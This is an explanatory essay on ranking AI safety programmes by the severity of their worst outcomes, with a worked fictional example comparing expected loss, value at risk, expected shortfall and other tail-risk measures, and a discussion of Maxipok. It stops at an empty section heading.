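# Prioritizing AI safety work by the severity of the worst outcomes

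## Reducing the chance of failure and reducing its severity

AI safety is a field of research and policy that aims to prevent artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, or to limit the harm they do cause. Much of its technical work concerns alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue the goals its designers intend. A failure is any outcome in which an AI system causes serious harm that its designers did not intend. Failures vary widely in severity, from a trading system that wipes out a pension fund to an AI system that takes control away from humans and causes their extinction.

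Most people who work on alignment want to make failures less likely. A smaller group, many of whom care most about preventing suffering, think some of the effort should instead go into making failures less severe, because some failures would be enormously worse than others and some may happen whatever anyone does. The same work often serves both aims, but when it doesn't, people with limited budgets have to choose between them.

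### Probability, severity and expected loss

Ordinary risk management combines the two quantities. Legislators in the European Union did so in the AI Act, where "risk" means, in the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, the probability of a harm taken together with its severity. The usual way to combine them is to multiply. Expected loss is the sum of every possible loss multiplied by its probability:

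expected loss = p₁L₁ + p₂L₂ + … + pₙLₙ

Here each p is the probability of one outcome and each L is the loss in that outcome. A 1% chance of losing 1,000 lives has the same expected loss as the certainty of losing ten. A very severe event can therefore matter as much as a common, less severe one, even if it is unlikely. People tend to dismiss improbable events as unrealistic, and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) warns against doing so.

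The probability and severity of a failure are harder to estimate than to multiply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk, in which 272 experts were surveyed in several rounds and could revise their answers after seeing one another's anonymous reasoning. The severity scale ran from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with the catastrophic level starting at, for example, a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of financial loss. Assuming that organisations and governments add no new AI-specific precautions, the experts estimated at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years for 18 of the 24 risks.

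The scale has no step above that, so a disaster that kills two million people scores 5, the same as one that kills everybody. Saeri and colleagues note that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale is reasonable for comparing disinformation with cyberattacks, but it cannot help anyone choose among the worst outcomes. There is no obvious replacement, either. Computer Weekly quotes the 2026 International AI Safety Report as finding "a lack of evidence" on how to measure the severity of emerging risks.

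Expected loss has a different limitation because it is an average, which can obscure how much of the loss comes from the worst tail, the small share of possible outcomes with the largest losses. It counts the tail only in proportion to its probability. Financial risk managers also use measures such as value at risk and expected shortfall to assess the tail separately.

### Making failure rarer, or making it less severe

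Engineers trying to make failure rarer often state their goal in "nines of reliability", a measure that Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) apply to AI in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*. If p is the probability of success, the number of nines is −log₁₀(1 − p), so 90% is one nine and 99.99% is four. Each added nine makes failure ten times less likely. Most technologies have a level of reliability that is good enough. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that no level is good enough when failure means an existential catastrophe (human extinction or another permanent loss of most of humanity's potential), because even one would be too many. Navaie (2026) holds alignment to a similar standard in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, because a 99.9% success rate, though excellent elsewhere in AI, is not reassuring if the remaining 0.1% could include such a catastrophe.

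Irreversibility is a good reason to prioritize disasters that nobody can undo over harms that people can repair, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports it as a common argument for attending to unlikely but extreme scenarios. But irreversibility does not help rank one irreversible outcome against another. Hendrycks and Mazeika call the risk of permanent catastrophes "limitlessly great". If every such catastrophe is limitlessly bad, replacing a worse one with a less bad one gains nothing.

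People who want to make failure less severe argue that some failures are much worse than others. Gloor (2016) made this argument early on in *Suffering-focused AI safety*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, writing that "things can go wrong to very different degrees". On Gloor's account, a truly good future requires many things to go right. The right people must build the first dominant AI system, know which values to give it and how to describe them, and guard against failures that are hard to foresee. Avoiding the few worst outcomes may require much less. Gloor therefore proposed research on "graceful fails", fail-safe measures that would make a loss of control less harmful without making it less likely.

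Tobias Baumann's *An introduction to worst-case AI safety* defines "worst-case AI safety" as technical safety work that concentrates on s-risks, which are risks of suffering on a scale that is large compared with all suffering expected in the future. This work applies the aim of reducing severity to suffering. It is a little broader than fail-safe design. An AI system that does just what its owners want could still cause vast suffering, and worst-case AI safety includes precautions built into such a system.

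Baumann thinks it would be a "striking coincidence" if alignment work were also the most effective way to prevent s-risks. A reader objected that computer science is full of such coincidences, since one set of search algorithms answers very different queries. Baumann agreed that engineers could in principle align an AI system with any goal, including preventing suffering, but expected them in practice to choose human values in general or some commercial purpose. He is less sure that worst-case work is easier than alignment work. If the hard part is getting any dependable guarantee about how an advanced system will behave, both kinds of work face that difficulty.

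The label "worst-case" can mislead, because Navaie uses it largely to discuss how a system behaves under hostile or unfamiliar conditions, with the aim that the system should never fail catastrophically. This is mostly a very strict attempt to make failure rarer, though Navaie also wants to limit how large failures can be.

Sometimes the two aims conflict. The philosophical paper *AI Safety* (2024) gives the example of a rock climber who is certain to fall. Chalk is meant to make her safer, but by improving her grip it lets her climb higher before she falls, which makes the accident worse. An AI safety measure would have the same effect if failure were certain, if more powerful systems failed more severely, and if the measure only postponed the first failure until the system was more powerful. This argument depends mostly on the assumption that failure is certain. If chalk gives the climber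 a fair chance of reaching the top, it may be well worth using, and judging whether it is requires weighing the smaller chance of a fall against the greater height.

### An invented example

Here is that sum for two imaginary safety programmes, using fictional numbers that are not estimates of real risks. The four possible outcomes are no failure, a contained failure from which society recovers, extinction, and a future containing suffering on a vast scale. A funder can pay for only one of the programmes.

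Programme A is successful alignment research of the usual kind. It halves the chance of a contained failure and makes extinction much less likely, but near misses make the suffering-heavy future slightly more likely. In a near miss, an AI system is almost aligned with human values, and the remaining error makes it worse than an indifferent one. Programme B is a fail-safe measure. It turns four out of five suffering-heavy futures into extinction but prevents no failures.

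| | Loss | Baseline | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No failure | 0 | 0.700 | 0.839 | 0.700 |
| Contained failure | 10 | 0.200 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| Extinction | 100 | 0.095 | 0.055 | 0.099 |
| Suffering-heavy future | 1,000 | 0.005 | 0.006 | 0.001 |
| **Chance of failure** | | **0.300** | **0.161** | **0.300** |
| **Expected loss** | | **16.5** | **12.5** | **12.9** |

The chance of failure is the sum of the three probabilities below "no failure". The expected losses come from multiplying each loss by its probability:

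- Baseline: 0.200 × 10 + 0.095 × 100 + 0.005 × 1,000 = 2 + 9.5 + 5 = 16.5
- Programme A: 0.100 × 10 + 0.055 × 100 + 0.006 × 1,000 = 1 + 5.5 + 6 = 12.5
- Programme B: 0.200 × 10 + 0.099 × 100 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 2 + 9.9 + 1 = 12.9

A funder who looks only at the chance of failure will see no benefit in Programme B, which leaves reliability at 0.52 nines while Programme A raises it to 0.79. A five-point severity scale like the one in the Delphi study would not show B's benefit either, because extinction and the suffering-heavy future are both in its top category. But the two programmes reduce expected loss by almost the same amount. B's entire reduction of 3.6 comes from moving 0.4% of the probability from one terrible outcome to another that is a tenth as bad.

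Programme A is still the better choice, but only narrowly. If the near misses raise the probability of the suffering-heavy future to 0.007 instead of 0.006, and the probability of no failure is lower by the same 0.001, A's expected loss is 13.5 and B is better. Two funders with identical values could therefore prefer different programmes only because their estimates of this probability differ by 0.001.

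The programmes also differ in how much of the remaining expected loss comes from the worst outcomes. Baumann (2021), in *Is most expected suffering due to worst-case outcomes?*, proposed measuring this concentration by dividing the expected suffering in the worst 1% of outcomes by total expected suffering. The same measure works for losses in general. In the baseline, the worst 1% consists of the suffering-heavy future (0.5%) and an equal probability of extinction, which together contribute 5.5 of the total expected loss of 16.5, or a third. The share rises to 51% under Programme A, because A removes so much of the milder loss, and drops to 15% under Programme B. A funder who has already paid for A therefore has more reason than before to consider work on the worst outcomes next.

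Nobody knows how concentrated the real distribution is. Baumann compared wars, natural disasters and crime, found only moderate support for concentrating on extremes, and recommended devoting a significant fraction of resources to the worst cases and the rest to other outcomes. Even a heavily concentrated tail could include more than one or two scenarios. By analogy, the richest 1% of Americans held 35% of the country's wealth in 2007, as the Center for Reducing Suffering's *On fat-tailed distributions and s-risks* points out, but that group included more than three million people who had made their money in many different ways.

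### Two reasons for preferring Programme B

Suppose a funder accepts every probability in the table and still prefers B. There are two quite separate ways to get there.

One is a judgement about the outcomes themselves. The funder may think that 1,000 is too low, and that a future full of suffering is at least twenty times as bad as extinction. With the loss set at 2,000, expected loss is 18.5 under A and 13.9 under B. This funder is still minimising expected loss. DiGiovanni argues similarly in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* that several moral views give priority to preventing intense suffering, and that the difference in suffering between the worst futures and a typical one may be far larger than the difference between a typical future and one with none. That argument doesn't require special caution about risk. Baumann calls the choice between alignment and worst-case safety "mainly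 a normative question", and he too is referring to a disagreement about how much suffering matters compared with a flourishing future.

The other way is to change the decision rule and keep the outcomes the same. The funder agrees that the suffering-heavy future has a loss of 1,000, but holds that bad outcomes should get more weight than their probability alone gives them. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, models the effect of such a rule when humanity faces a long happy future, a middling one, early extinction or a long miserable future. The miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good, and a hundred times less likely. By expected value, a charity that reduces the risk of extinction ranks above doing nothing, which ranks above a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity. A moderately risk-averse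 rule reverses this ranking, even with the same values and probabilities. Pettigrew does not endorse the result, and expects many readers to treat it as a reason to reject one of the premises.

The two views are easy to confuse because their arithmetic can be identical. Counting the suffering-heavy future in the original table at twice its probability, with the extra weight taken from the no-failure outcome, gives a weighted sum of losses of 18.5 for A and 13.9 for B. These are the same figures as before, since 0.012 × 1,000 equals 0.006 × 2,000. An observer who sees only that the funder chose B cannot tell which view the funder holds.

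Everyday language blurs the difference further. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* introduces a special concern for "avoiding the worst" with a choice between a 99% chance of saving ten people and a 1% chance of saving 900. The expected numbers saved are 9.9 and 9, yet someone might choose the long shot because it seems especially important not to let 900 people die. That could mean that 900 deaths are more than 90 times as bad as ten, or that the worst case deserves extra weight. Rethink Priorities' later models give the worst case extra weight, but the intuition is compatible with either interpretation.

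Removing the uncertainty shows how the two views differ. If the funder must choose between certain extinction and a certain future of vast suffering, a weighting rule makes no difference, so any strong preference must come from how bad the funder thinks each outcome is. The views are also open to different objections. A proof that rational people must maximise expected value would defeat the case for extra weight but not DiGiovanni's argument. It would be more damaging to show that suffering on a vast scale is no worse than extinction. If both losses are 100, Programme B only replaces one catastrophe with another that is equally bad. Its expected loss is then the same as the baseline's, and no amount of extra weight on bad outcomes can make it worth paying for.

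## Measures of tail risk and what makes one coherent

A risk measure is a rule that turns a distribution of possible losses into one number. Most of the theory comes from banking, where regulators use these numbers to set how much capital a bank must hold. The mathematics works for any loss that people can quantify, and Rockafellar's *Coherent Approaches to Risk in Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2007) lists pollution and safety hazards alongside money. Scoring the tail separately is useful for comparing AI safety programmes because a large reduction in mild failures then cannot hide an increase in terrible ones.

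### Value at risk and expected shortfall

Value at risk (VaR) at level α is the smallest loss z for which the probability of losing z or less is at least α:

VaR(α) = min { z : P(L ≤ z) ≥ α }

In the baseline of the invented example, the probability of losing 10 or less is 90% and the probability of losing 100 or less is 99.5%. The 99% VaR is therefore 100, the loss from extinction, and it is also 100 under Programmes A and B. A funder who compared the programmes by VaR would rank them equally, although the suffering-heavy future is six times as likely under A as under B. Raising the loss in that future from 1,000 to a million would not change any of the three VaRs. Föllmer and Weber (2015), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Risk Measures for Capital Determination*, describe such risks as "hidden" behind the threshold.

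Expected shortfall (ES) averages VaR over every level above α:

ES(α) = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR(u) du, with u running from α to 1

At α = 99% this is the average loss in the worst 1% of cases:

- Baseline: (0.005 × 1,000 + 0.005 × 100) / 0.01 = 550
- Programme A: (0.006 × 1,000 + 0.004 × 100) / 0.01 = 640
- Programme B: (0.001 × 1,000 + 0.009 × 100) / 0.01 = 190

On this measure Programme A is worse than doing nothing, even though it has the lowest expected loss of the three, because ES includes the extra near misses but not the other failures that A prevents.

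The calculation uses only part of the probability of extinction, just enough to fill the 1%. Many papers define ES more simply, as the average loss given that the loss reaches VaR. *Expected Shortfall Regression via Optimization* (2026) does so for continuous distributions, where the two definitions give the same result because no single loss has positive probability. They differ for a table with four outcomes. The average of all losses of 100 or more is 145 in the baseline, and the average of all losses above 100 is 1,000 in all three cases. Rockafellar and Uryasev (2002), in *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions*, dealt with this problem by splitting the probability at the threshold, as the calculation above does.

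The size of the tail is the funder's choice, and it matters a great deal:

| Measure | Baseline | Programme A | Programme B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Expected loss | 16.5 | 12.5 | 12.9 |
| ES, worst 30% | 55.0 | 41.7 | 43.0 |
| ES, worst 5% | 190 | 208 | 118 |
| ES, worst 1% | 550 | 640 | 190 |
| ES, worst 0.1% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Maximum loss | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 99% VaR | 100 | 100 | 100 |

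Programme A wins when the tail includes more than 26% of cases. B wins for smaller tails until the tail shrinks to 0.1%, when neither wins because the tail consists entirely of the suffering-heavy future whatever the funder does. Maximum loss always has this defect. A programme that cut the probability of the suffering-heavy future to one in a billion would leave the maximum at 1,000, so a worst-case rule would give no reason to fund it. Rockafellar attributes the appeal of worst-case rules to the fact that they need no probabilities, but the programmes in this example change only the probabilities.

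Computing ES looks as if it requires finding VaR first. In *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk* (2000), Rockafellar and Uryasev found a formula that yields both at once:

ES(α) = the minimum over c of { c + E[max(0, L − c)] / (1 − α) }

The number c can be read as a reserve that the funder sets aside for certain. The funder also pays a penalty on any loss above c, which is 100 per unit when α is 99%. In the baseline, a reserve of 10 costs 1,360 in total, a reserve of 100 costs 100 + (0.005 × 900)/0.01 = 550, and a reserve of 1,000 costs 1,000. The lowest total is the ES, and the reserve that achieves it is the VaR (the smallest such reserve, if there are several). When there are finitely many scenarios and losses depend linearly on the decision, the whole problem becomes a linear programme, which computers solve quickly even at large scale. Machine-learning researchers use the same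 formula to train models on their worst cases.

### The four axioms

Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, asked which properties a sensible risk measure should have, and proposed four. Write ρ(X) for the score of an uncertain loss X. The measure is coherent if it satisfies all of these:

- Monotonicity: if X ≤ Y in every scenario, then ρ(X) ≤ ρ(Y).
- Translation invariance: ρ(X + m) = ρ(X) + m for any fixed amount m.
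- Positive homogeneity: ρ(λX) = λρ(X) for any λ ≥ 0.
- Subadditivity: ρ(X + Y) ≤ ρ(X) + ρ(Y).

The reasons are easiest to see for a bank whose score is the capital it must hold. A portfolio that never loses more than another should not need more capital. An extra loss of m that is certain to occur needs exactly m more capital, and a position twice the size needs twice as much. Subadditivity expresses the idea that diversification does not add risk. Rockafellar points out that if a measure violated it, a bank might gain by dividing its portfolio into smaller and smaller pieces.

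VaR satisfies the other three axioms but not subadditivity. For example, suppose two independent loans each have a 4% chance of losing 100. Each loan has a 96% chance of no loss, so its 95% VaR is 0. The pair has only a 0.96² = 92.16% chance of no loss, so its 95% VaR is 100. Capital requirements based on VaR would therefore be 0 for each loan separately but 100 for the two together.

ES gives a more sensible result. Each loan has an ES of 0.04 × 100 / 0.05 = 80 over the worst 5% of cases. For the pair, both loans default with probability 0.16%, and the other 4.84 percentage points of the worst 5% are cases where only one defaults. The pair's ES is (0.0016 × 200 + 0.0484 × 100) / 0.05 = 103.2, well below 160, the sum of the two loans' separate ES values.

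*Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) gives the usual textbook version, which uses bonds with a 3% chance of default and has the same result. Föllmer and Weber note that VaR does not fail in this way when losses follow a joint normal distribution. The failure occurs with rare, large, all-or-nothing losses, such as an AI catastrophe would cause.

Coherence is a weak requirement in other respects. Expected loss is coherent, though Rockafellar calls it "feeble" as a way of guarding against risk. Maximum loss is coherent too, and so is picking one possible future and ignoring all the others, which is a reckless way to plan. The axioms do exclude some reasonable-looking rules, such as adding the standard deviation to the mean. Suppose the funder receives a free lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning 1,000. Its mean loss is −10 and its standard deviation is 99.5, so it scores 89.5, while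 having no ticket scores 0. The ticket scores as riskier than no ticket even though it can never lose money, which violates monotonicity.

There is a large family of coherent measures between expected loss and maximum loss. Spectral measures, which Acerbi introduced, give every level of VaR its own weight:

ρ(L) = ∫ φ(u) VaR(u) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The weights φ(u) are never negative and add up to one. In *Statistical robustness and time consistency in risk averse optimization* (2026), Shapiro and Li recount Acerbi's condition for coherence, that the weights must never fall as losses get worse. ES meets this condition because it gives no weight to levels below α and equal weight to those above. VaR fails it, since it puts all its weight on one level and none on anything worse.

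A spectral measure lets the funder count ordinary failures and extreme ones together. Suppose the score is a mixture of expected loss and ES over the worst 1%. Programme B overtakes A once ES has a weight of about 0.09%, and A becomes worse than doing nothing once that weight reaches about 4.3%. A milder spectral measure, which Föllmer and Weber attribute to Cherny and Madan, is the expected loss in the worse of two independent draws from the distribution. It is 31.2 for the baseline, 24.4 for A and 24.0 for B, so even this measure reverses the ranking by expected loss. Risk-weighted expected utility, which some philosophers favour, also weights outcomes by rank.

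### Coherent measures as worst cases over models

Artzner and colleagues also showed that scenario-based methods are universal for coherent measures. Under mild technical conditions, every coherent measure is the worst expected loss over some set 𝒬 of probability models, and every such set defines a coherent measure:

ρ(L) = the largest E_Q[L] over all models Q in 𝒬

For expected loss, the set contains only the funder's own model. For maximum loss, it contains every possible model, including one in which the worst outcome is certain. Föllmer and Weber show that the set for ES contains every model in which no outcome is more than 1/(1 − α) times as likely as in the funder's model, which is 100 times at the 99% level.

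In the baseline, the most pessimistic allowed model multiplies the 0.5% chance of the suffering-heavy future by 100, to 50%. It assigns the other 50% to extinction, so the expected loss is 550, the same as before. In the most pessimistic allowed model, the chance of the suffering-heavy future is 60% under A and 10% under B.

A funder can therefore arrive at ES by doubting the probabilities and planning for the worst model that seems credible, without caring more about bad outcomes than their probability warrants. Doubts much smaller than a factor of 100 can change the choice. If the true probability of any outcome could be up to three times its estimate, Programme A still has the lower worst-case expected loss, at 37.5 against 38.7, but with a factor of four Programme B does, at 49.6 against 50. This is a third reason to choose Programme B, besides thinking the suffering-heavy future worse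 than 1,000 and giving bad outcomes extra weight. It is still pessimistic, because the funder judges each programme by its own worst model instead of averaging over several. Föllmer and Weber connect this approach with Gilboa and Schmeidler's work on people who dislike unknown probabilities.

An outcome that the funder never thought of, and so left out of the table, has zero probability in every model in the ES set, because multiplying zero by 100 still gives zero. A funder worried about unforeseen catastrophes would need a set that includes models not made by rescaling the original estimates. The general theorem allows this, and Föllmer and Weber stress that a coherent measure need not start from any single probability model.

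Convex risk measures also account for how plausible each model is. They subtract a penalty from each model's expected loss, with larger penalties for less plausible models, and take the largest result. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) treats this formula as the link between risk measurement and stress testing, because a stress test is also a search for the worst loss in a family of scenarios.

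### Objections to expected shortfall

Bank regulators have largely accepted the case for ES. *Quantitative Methods in Finance* recounts that the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, replaced VaR at 99% with ES at 97.5% in its rules on market risk. For normally distributed losses the two are almost the same, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. The change therefore barely affects the capital requirement for a bank with such losses, but raises it for one with a heavy tail. In the running example, ES at 97.5% is 280 for the baseline, 316 for A and 136 for B, while VaR at 99% is 100 for all three.

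One of critics' two main complaints about ES is that it is harder to check against experience. To backtest a 99% VaR forecast, a bank can count the days on which losses exceed it, which should be about two or three in a year of 250 trading days. Backtesting ES also requires judging the size of those few losses.

Föllmer and Weber describe a sharper version of this complaint that Gneiting made in 2011. A scoring rule for forecasts should give the best average score to the forecaster who reports the true value, and statisticians call a quantity elicitable if such a rule exists. The mean is elicitable because the true mean minimises the average squared error. VaR is elicitable with a rule that, at the 99% level, penalises each unit of underestimation 99 times as heavily as a unit of overestimation, but no scoring rule meets this standard for ES.

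A small example proves that no scoring rule works for ES. One distribution is a certain loss of 50, and another has a 0.5% chance of losing 100 and otherwise no loss. Both have an ES of 50 over the worst 1%. If a scoring rule worked for ES, 50 would be the best forecast for both. It would also be the best forecast when a fair coin decides between them, because the average score under the mixture is the average of the two average scores. But the mixture has a 0.25% chance of losing 100 and a 50% chance of losing 50, so its ES is (0.0025 × 100 + 0.0075 × 50) / 0.01 = 62.5.

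Fissler and Ziegel (2016) replied that ES and VaR are elicitable as a pair, so a forecaster who reports both can receive a proper score. The reserve formula makes this plausible, since VaR is the reserve that minimises the cost and ES is the minimum cost. Föllmer and Weber also cite Acerbi and Székely, who question how far backtesting depends on elicitability. Statisticians are still refining the tests, and *On E-Backtesting* (2026) examines how much data the tests need.

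Expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that are also elicitable on their own. The 99% expectile is the number m for which 99 times the expected amount by which losses exceed m equals the expected amount by which they fall short of it. In the running example it is about 340 for the baseline, 378 for A and 101 for B, which is the same ranking that ES gives. Expectiles are harder to explain to a board than "the average of the worst 1%", which may be why banks have been slow to adopt them.

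This dispute matters much less for AI catastrophes than for banks. A bank can test its forecasts against 250 days of observed losses, but no one can build a comparable record for extinction. The lack of a track record is a serious reason to distrust any estimate for the worst 1% of outcomes, but it is an equally good reason to distrust a 99% VaR.

The other complaint is that ES is too sensitive to errors in the data. Cont, Deguest and Scandolo argued in 2010 that coherence and robustness conflict, and Shapiro and Li have since proved a general version. If we move a tiny probability ε of any loss distribution to a loss of size κ, a spectral coherent measure gives the new distribution a score of at least (1 − ε) times the old score, plus εκ. However small ε is, a large enough κ makes the score arbitrarily large. Shapiro and Li extend the result to every coherent measure that depends only on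 the distribution of losses, provided that probability can be divided arbitrarily finely.

Suppose the running example also includes a one-in-a-million chance of an outcome a million times worse than the suffering-heavy future. In the baseline, this raises ES over the worst 1% from 550 to about 100,550 but leaves the 99% VaR at 100. Expected loss is in principle just as sensitive to the added outcome as ES, and rises from 16.5 to about 1,016.

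Shapiro and Li mention that some authors consider this sensitivity an advantage of ES. For a funder worried about the worst outcomes it plainly is one, because a measure that stayed the same when a possible catastrophe became a million times worse would be useless to them. But it also gives enormous influence to whoever proposes the most extreme scenario. If neither programme affects the added outcome, both scores rise by nearly the same amount and B still wins. If someone argues that A would halve its probability, however, A's score falls by about 50,000. That is more than a hundred times the gap of 450 that separated the programmes, so a guess about a one-in-a-million event outweighs everything else in the table.

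Cont and colleagues proposed a compromise called range value-at-risk, which *Dynamic portfolio selection under range value-at-risk with logarithmic returns* (2026) uses to choose investments. It averages VaR over a band of levels and leaves out the most extreme ones. With a band from 99% to 99.9%, the baseline in the running example scores 500, A scores 600 and B scores 100. B's score ignores the remaining 0.1% chance of a suffering-heavy future. This may be reasonable for a bank trying to keep a data error out of its capital requirement, but it omits what someone concerned mainly with the worst 0.1% wants to measure.

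The contrast between a robust VaR and a fragile ES is also less clear than it looks. Föllmer and Weber report that Krätschmer, Schied and Zähle treated robustness as a matter of degree, and that ES reaches the highest degree possible for a convex measure based on the loss distribution. VaR can jump when losses come in a few widely separated sizes. Under Programme B, the 99.9% VaR is 100. If the probability of the suffering-heavy future were 0.11% instead of 0.10%, it would be 1,000, while ES over the worst 1% would rise only from 190 to 199. *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues, 2026) finds that the threshold ES depends on can also move abruptly when there is almost no probability near it.

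Their results on decisions are more worrying for anyone estimating ES from data. They construct a heavy-tailed loss distribution and two options, one of which has a lower true ES. Changing a single observation can reverse which option looks better in the sample, and the chance of drawing such a sample falls slowly as the sample grows. For one moderately heavy tail, this chance is at least of order 1/√n for n observations, ignoring logarithmic factors. Mulumudi and colleagues also bound how much a small error in the distribution can change ES. The bound is inversely proportional to the tail's probability, so it is 100 times larger for the worst 1% than for the whole distribution. With a heavy enough tail, making the error a thousand times smaller makes the bound only ten times smaller.

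One proposed estimator limits extreme losses, splits the data into blocks and takes the median of the blocks' results. It tolerates some corrupted data but is impractical for problems with many variables. All of this assumes that the average loss is finite, which some models of disasters do not guarantee. A more basic problem is that these methods are designed to make good use of many observations. *Estimation risk in conditional expectiles* (2026) notes that VaR and ES both depend heavily on the shape of the tail. For AI catastrophes, that shape comes from judgement rather than a sample, and no statistical estimator can correct a wrong judgement.

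### The axioms applied to a single catastrophe

A bank faces thousands of losses, measures them in money and expects to be in business next year. None of this holds for the choice between Programmes A and B. There, the percentages express degrees of belief, and the score ranks programmes instead of setting an amount of capital. Rockafellar considers expected values suitable mainly for long-run operations, in which good and bad luck even out. This seems to favour tail measures when there is only one draw, but ES is also an average, taken over the tail. If the objection to expected values is that humanity will experience one outcome and not the mean of several, it applies equally to the mean of the worst 1% of outcomes.

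Of the coherence axioms, monotonicity transfers best from finance to AI safety. Under this axiom, a programme should not get a worse score than another if its outcome is at least as good in every scenario. Applying it doesn't require a unit of loss, only agreement on which outcomes are worse. That agreement may still be difficult to reach, since not everyone thinks a future full of suffering is worse than extinction.

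Positive homogeneity can be read as a statement about units or about the world. As a statement about units, it means that multiplying every loss in the table by seven multiplies every score by seven and leaves the ranking unchanged, which is what people need when they have no agreed unit. As a statement about the world, it would mean that a disaster with twice as many victims is exactly twice as bad. Finance researchers dropped the axiom partly because very large positions are disproportionately hard to sell, and Föllmer and Weber find it questionable that an acceptable position should stay acceptable at any size. Similarly, killing everyone is arguably much more than twice as bad as killing half of humanity, because nobody is left to recover. A funder can include that judgement in the losses themselves and use the axiom only for units.

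People's real disagreement is about the ratio between losses, which changing the unit does not settle. If extinction stays at 100 and the loss in the suffering-heavy future is S, B beats A on expected loss only when S is above 1,080, so the funder must decide whether that future is more or less than 10.8 times as bad as extinction. On ES over the worst 1%, A scores 0.6S + 40 and B scores 0.1S + 90, so B wins whenever S is above 100. To prefer B on this measure, the funder only has to think that the suffering-heavy future is worse than extinction, by any margin.

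That is an advantage when nobody can agree on the numbers, but it can also lead to a poor choice. If S is 101, hardly worse than extinction, B still has the better ES, 100.1 against 100.6. The funder would give up a programme that cuts the chance of failure from 30% to 16% for a nearly worthless improvement in the tail. If the worst 1% contained three or more kinds of outcome instead of two, the ranking would depend on the ratios again.

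VaR needs even less agreement. It identifies an outcome by its rank, so the 99% VaR in the example is extinction whatever number people assign to extinction. This makes VaR the measure best suited to cases with no agreed unit, even though it fails the coherence test and still can't distinguish A from B.

Translation invariance loses its original purpose here, because no reserve can make extinction acceptable in the way that a bank's cash can cover a bad loan. The axiom still implies that a harm common to every scenario should not affect the choice between programmes. This is usually sensible, but it can fail if an earlier disaster changes how much a later one matters. For example, losing a thousand people has a different significance when only two thousand are left. *Robust quasi-convex risk measures and applications* (Centrone, Hitaj and colleagues, 2026) builds measures that take account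 of uncertain models without assuming translation invariance.

Subadditivity matters for AI regulation as well as for investment portfolios, and the loan example carries over almost unchanged. Suppose two AI developers take the place of the loans, each with an independent 4% chance of causing human extinction. The loss from extinction is 100, whether one developer causes it or both do. The 95% VaR is still 0 for each developer and 100 for the pair. With twenty such developers, the chance of extinction is 56%, but a regulator who examined each one by its 95% VaR would measure the risk of each as 0. ES over the worst 5% would be 80 for each of them.

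However, subadditivity covers only losses that add up or overlap. Some harms make each other worse, as when a cyberattack disables hospitals during a pandemic. The combined loss then exceeds the sum of the two separate losses, and the axiom does not limit its score. A regulator who added up separate ES scores could underestimate the danger.

The four axioms also don't address how risk measurements should fit together over time. A bank recalculates its risk every day, and a funder of safety work has to keep making decisions for as long as the catastrophe hasn't happened. A funder who minimizes ES can choose a plan today and reject it tomorrow. For example, say a fair coin decides whether somebody builds a dangerous system. If they do, the funder can choose a precaution with a certain loss of 10, or one with a 10% chance of losing 15 and otherwise no loss. If they don't, there is no loss. Before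 the coin toss, ES over the worst 10% of cases is 10 for the certain loss and 7.5 for the gamble, so the funder plans to gamble. If the system is then built, ES is 10 for the certain loss and 15 for the gamble, so the funder switches to the certain loss, even though the original plan had already allowed for this outcome.

Shapiro and Li show how to construct scoring rules for later stages that keep a given plan optimal, but these rules are tailored to the plan. The natural alternative is to use coherent measures at each stage that combine into the original score. They note that, among measures that depend only on the distribution of losses, this works only for expected loss, which favours Programme A, and maximum loss, which is 1,000 whatever the funder does.

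## How bad the worst outcomes are compared with extinction

Every measure of risk depends on losses that somebody has chosen, such as the 100 for extinction and the 1,000 for the suffering-heavy future in the running example. Many people who work on existential risk would put the two much closer together. If both score 100, Programme A is clearly better, with an expected loss of 7.1 against 12 for Programme B. The case for B therefore depends on how much worse than extinction the worst futures are.

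### Maxipok and Dichotomy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a rule, Maxipok, that does not depend on this comparison. Under it, anyone pursuing the impartial good should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", one that avoids existential catastrophe. In the running example, the OK outcomes are no failure and a contained failure. Their combined probability is 90% in the baseline and under Programme B, and 93.9% under Programme A. A funder who follows Maxipok will therefore choose A over B, however bad the suffering-heavy future is.

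William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue against Maxipok in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026). They think Maxipok would be justified if possible futures fell into two tight clusters, one with little or no value and the other with very high value, and nobody could move the outcome outside them. They call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom accepted that the concept of existential risk is less useful if plausible futures vary continuously in how good they are.

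To show how Maxipok can go wrong, MacAskill and Assadi split the benefit of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The subscript 0 stands for doing nothing and x for the action:

gain in expected value = (Pₓ − P₀)K₀ + Pₓ(Kₓ − K₀)

Suppose a world government would cut the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would also lock in authoritarian controls that make the whole future 5% less valuable. On a scale where extinction is 0 and survival without the controls is 1, the lower risk adds 0.01 and the controls subtract 0.05, so the world government makes things worse by 0.04. It is still the better choice under maxipok, because only the reduction in extinction risk counts.

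Programme B does not appear in either part, because it leaves P at 90% and does nothing for futures without a catastrophe. The formula is exact only if all existential catastrophes are equally bad, so a funder considering B needs another term for the value of the future after a catastrophe. *Against Maxipok*, Forethought's summary of the paper, describes an existential catastrophe as making the future "roughly as bad as human extinction", which doesn't fit a future dominated by suffering.

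### Whether futures fall into two clusters

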